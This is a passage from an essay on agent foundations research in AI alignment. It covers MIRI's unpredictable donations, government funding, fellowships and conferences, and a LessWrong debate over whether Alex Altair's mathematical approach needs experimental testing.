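Donations could be large, but they were unpredictable. MIRI's fundraisers brought in $597,000 in 2014 and $955,000 in 2015. In 2016, after Open Philanthropy published its critical review and announced its $500,000 grant, MIRI had raised only about $384,000 with four days of its fundraiser left. MIRI worried that donors expected the foundation to pay for everything, or had taken the grant as a signal to give less. The critic who bet against Shulman suspected that the review itself had discouraged donors. Under any of these explanations, one foundation's decision had affected how much many other donors gave, and therefore how much money was available for salaries.

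Governments have begun to pay for some theoretical work, including that of Kosoy's group. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which started in 2025 with £15 million, invites proposals in fields such as learning theory, game theory and computational complexity. It does not name agent foundations as a field. Research like Kosoy's fits the named fields easily, but someone working on counterpossibles would have to present the problem as a contribution to one of them.

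Training has been more uneven. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa describes joining a MIRI team in September 2022. The team began with three people and added three more, two of them from MATS, a programme that matches newcomers to AI safety with mentors. They tried to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Soares "loosely mentored" them in what Kwa called "a pretty strange format", talking to them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. If those were five-day weeks, this averages more than three hours a week, but the team could have spent five weeks on a wrong approach before he returned.

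Dovetail, a research group led by Alex Altair, offers another route. It does mathematical research on the nature of agents and has run a fellowship for people who want to learn to do it, but a fellowship does little for someone who later wants to leave the subject. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* compares this with machine learning research on safety, where a newcomer can take a master's degree and then a doctorate, often with a scholarship, or spend a few years gaining useful experience in an ordinary industry job. Knowledge of agent foundations is of little use elsewhere, so a person who tries it and fails loses more than one who tries machine learning and fails.

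The same post points out that agent foundations has no equivalent to submitting a paper. Forum comments can be as thorough as a referee's report, as the replies to MacAskill were, and they arrive much faster. But nobody has to read a post, and its author does not have to answer objections before publishing. A newcomer whose post attracts no comments does not learn whether it was wrong, unclear or unnoticed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a broader version of this criticism. AI safety researchers built their own system for training, funding and publishing partly because academic publishing was too slow, and they may be solving academia's problems "by creating their own".

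Conferences have reduced the researchers' isolation, but they last only a few days and do not provide jobs. ILIAD, which focuses on mathematical approaches to alignment, was first held in 2024. The 2025 agent foundations conference took place at Carnegie Mellon, where researchers without university posts could talk to people who had them.

### Which standard should apply?

Better institutions would still need some way to tell good work from bad. In a 2025 LessWrong post, "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science", Altair argued that the field fits the standards of neither science nor mathematics. Scientists observe something and look for a theory that explains it, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. He thinks researchers already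 know the relevant laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what follows from them. He therefore spends his time trying to prove theorems, and questions about what experiments he plans seem misplaced to him.

His model is the theory of computation. People designed programming languages that could express any computation before they built machines that could carry out any computation, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed. Altair also described Alan Turing as trying to understand computation to build better computers. Two readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed, and that his practical work on computers came later.

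This correction weakens the comparison. Mathematicians could see at once why Turing's result mattered, because they already wanted the answer. Altair is still looking for the right mathematical objects to study, so no established group of specialists is waiting for his answer.

The longest reply to the post came from a reader who found it hard to believe that experiments could be irrelevant. The reader argued that countless elegant mathematical theories describe nothing in the world, that people remember only the few that turned out to be useful, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. We therefore have to test a theory of agents to find out whether it is useful. Altair had said that powerful agents do not exist yet, that creating them for an experiment would be far too dangerous, and that existing AI models do not show what he wants to understand. The reader answered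 that people and current AI models are both partial agents, and that experiments on the models are cheap. The reader saw no reason to trust a theory that applies to neither of them when it is applied to the first really powerful systems, which will probably be just as messy.

This is a strong argument, and the reader made it more specific by proposing a question to investigate. People behave like agents with stable goals in some ways and not in others. A theory of agency should specify which parts of their behaviour, and of AI models' behaviour, it describes. Proofs can't settle that without evidence about how people and models behave.

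Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that came from thought rather than experiment, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". This reader added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested and corrected them and threw out the ones that failed. That is broadly true of the physics and biology examples, but the list also included logic and Turing machines, which owed much less to experiments.

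Altair then explained that he had not meant to reject all contact with reality. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world, and he intended to apply any theory that made strong claims. After more than three years he did not yet have one, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. Another critic compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because it concerns extremely high energies. Altair answered that he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked to see such predictions.

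A reader from academic mathematics said that Solomonoff's theory of prediction had led them to expect language models to be reasonably good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs without special training, and they apparently are. Other research had found that training a model on a similar task first made it better at predicting ordinary text. The reader admitted that the connection was very loose. Many people with no interest in Solomonoff might have expected a good general predictor to do well at predicting program output, so the result supports the theory only a little.

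Altair and his critics therefore agree that the theory must eventually face evidence, and disagree mainly about how soon. Altair may be right that testing comes later, since researchers cannot test a theory before stating it. But mathematicians can show a referee proofs and scientists can show data, while a researcher who has neither yet must ask a funder or a hiring committee to trust their judgement for years. The argument that current models are too unlike agents to be worth studying has also weakened since 2025, because AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own and work in teams. Researchers have already tried games between readable programs on language models, which is one way to start checking the theory without waiting for more dangerous systems.
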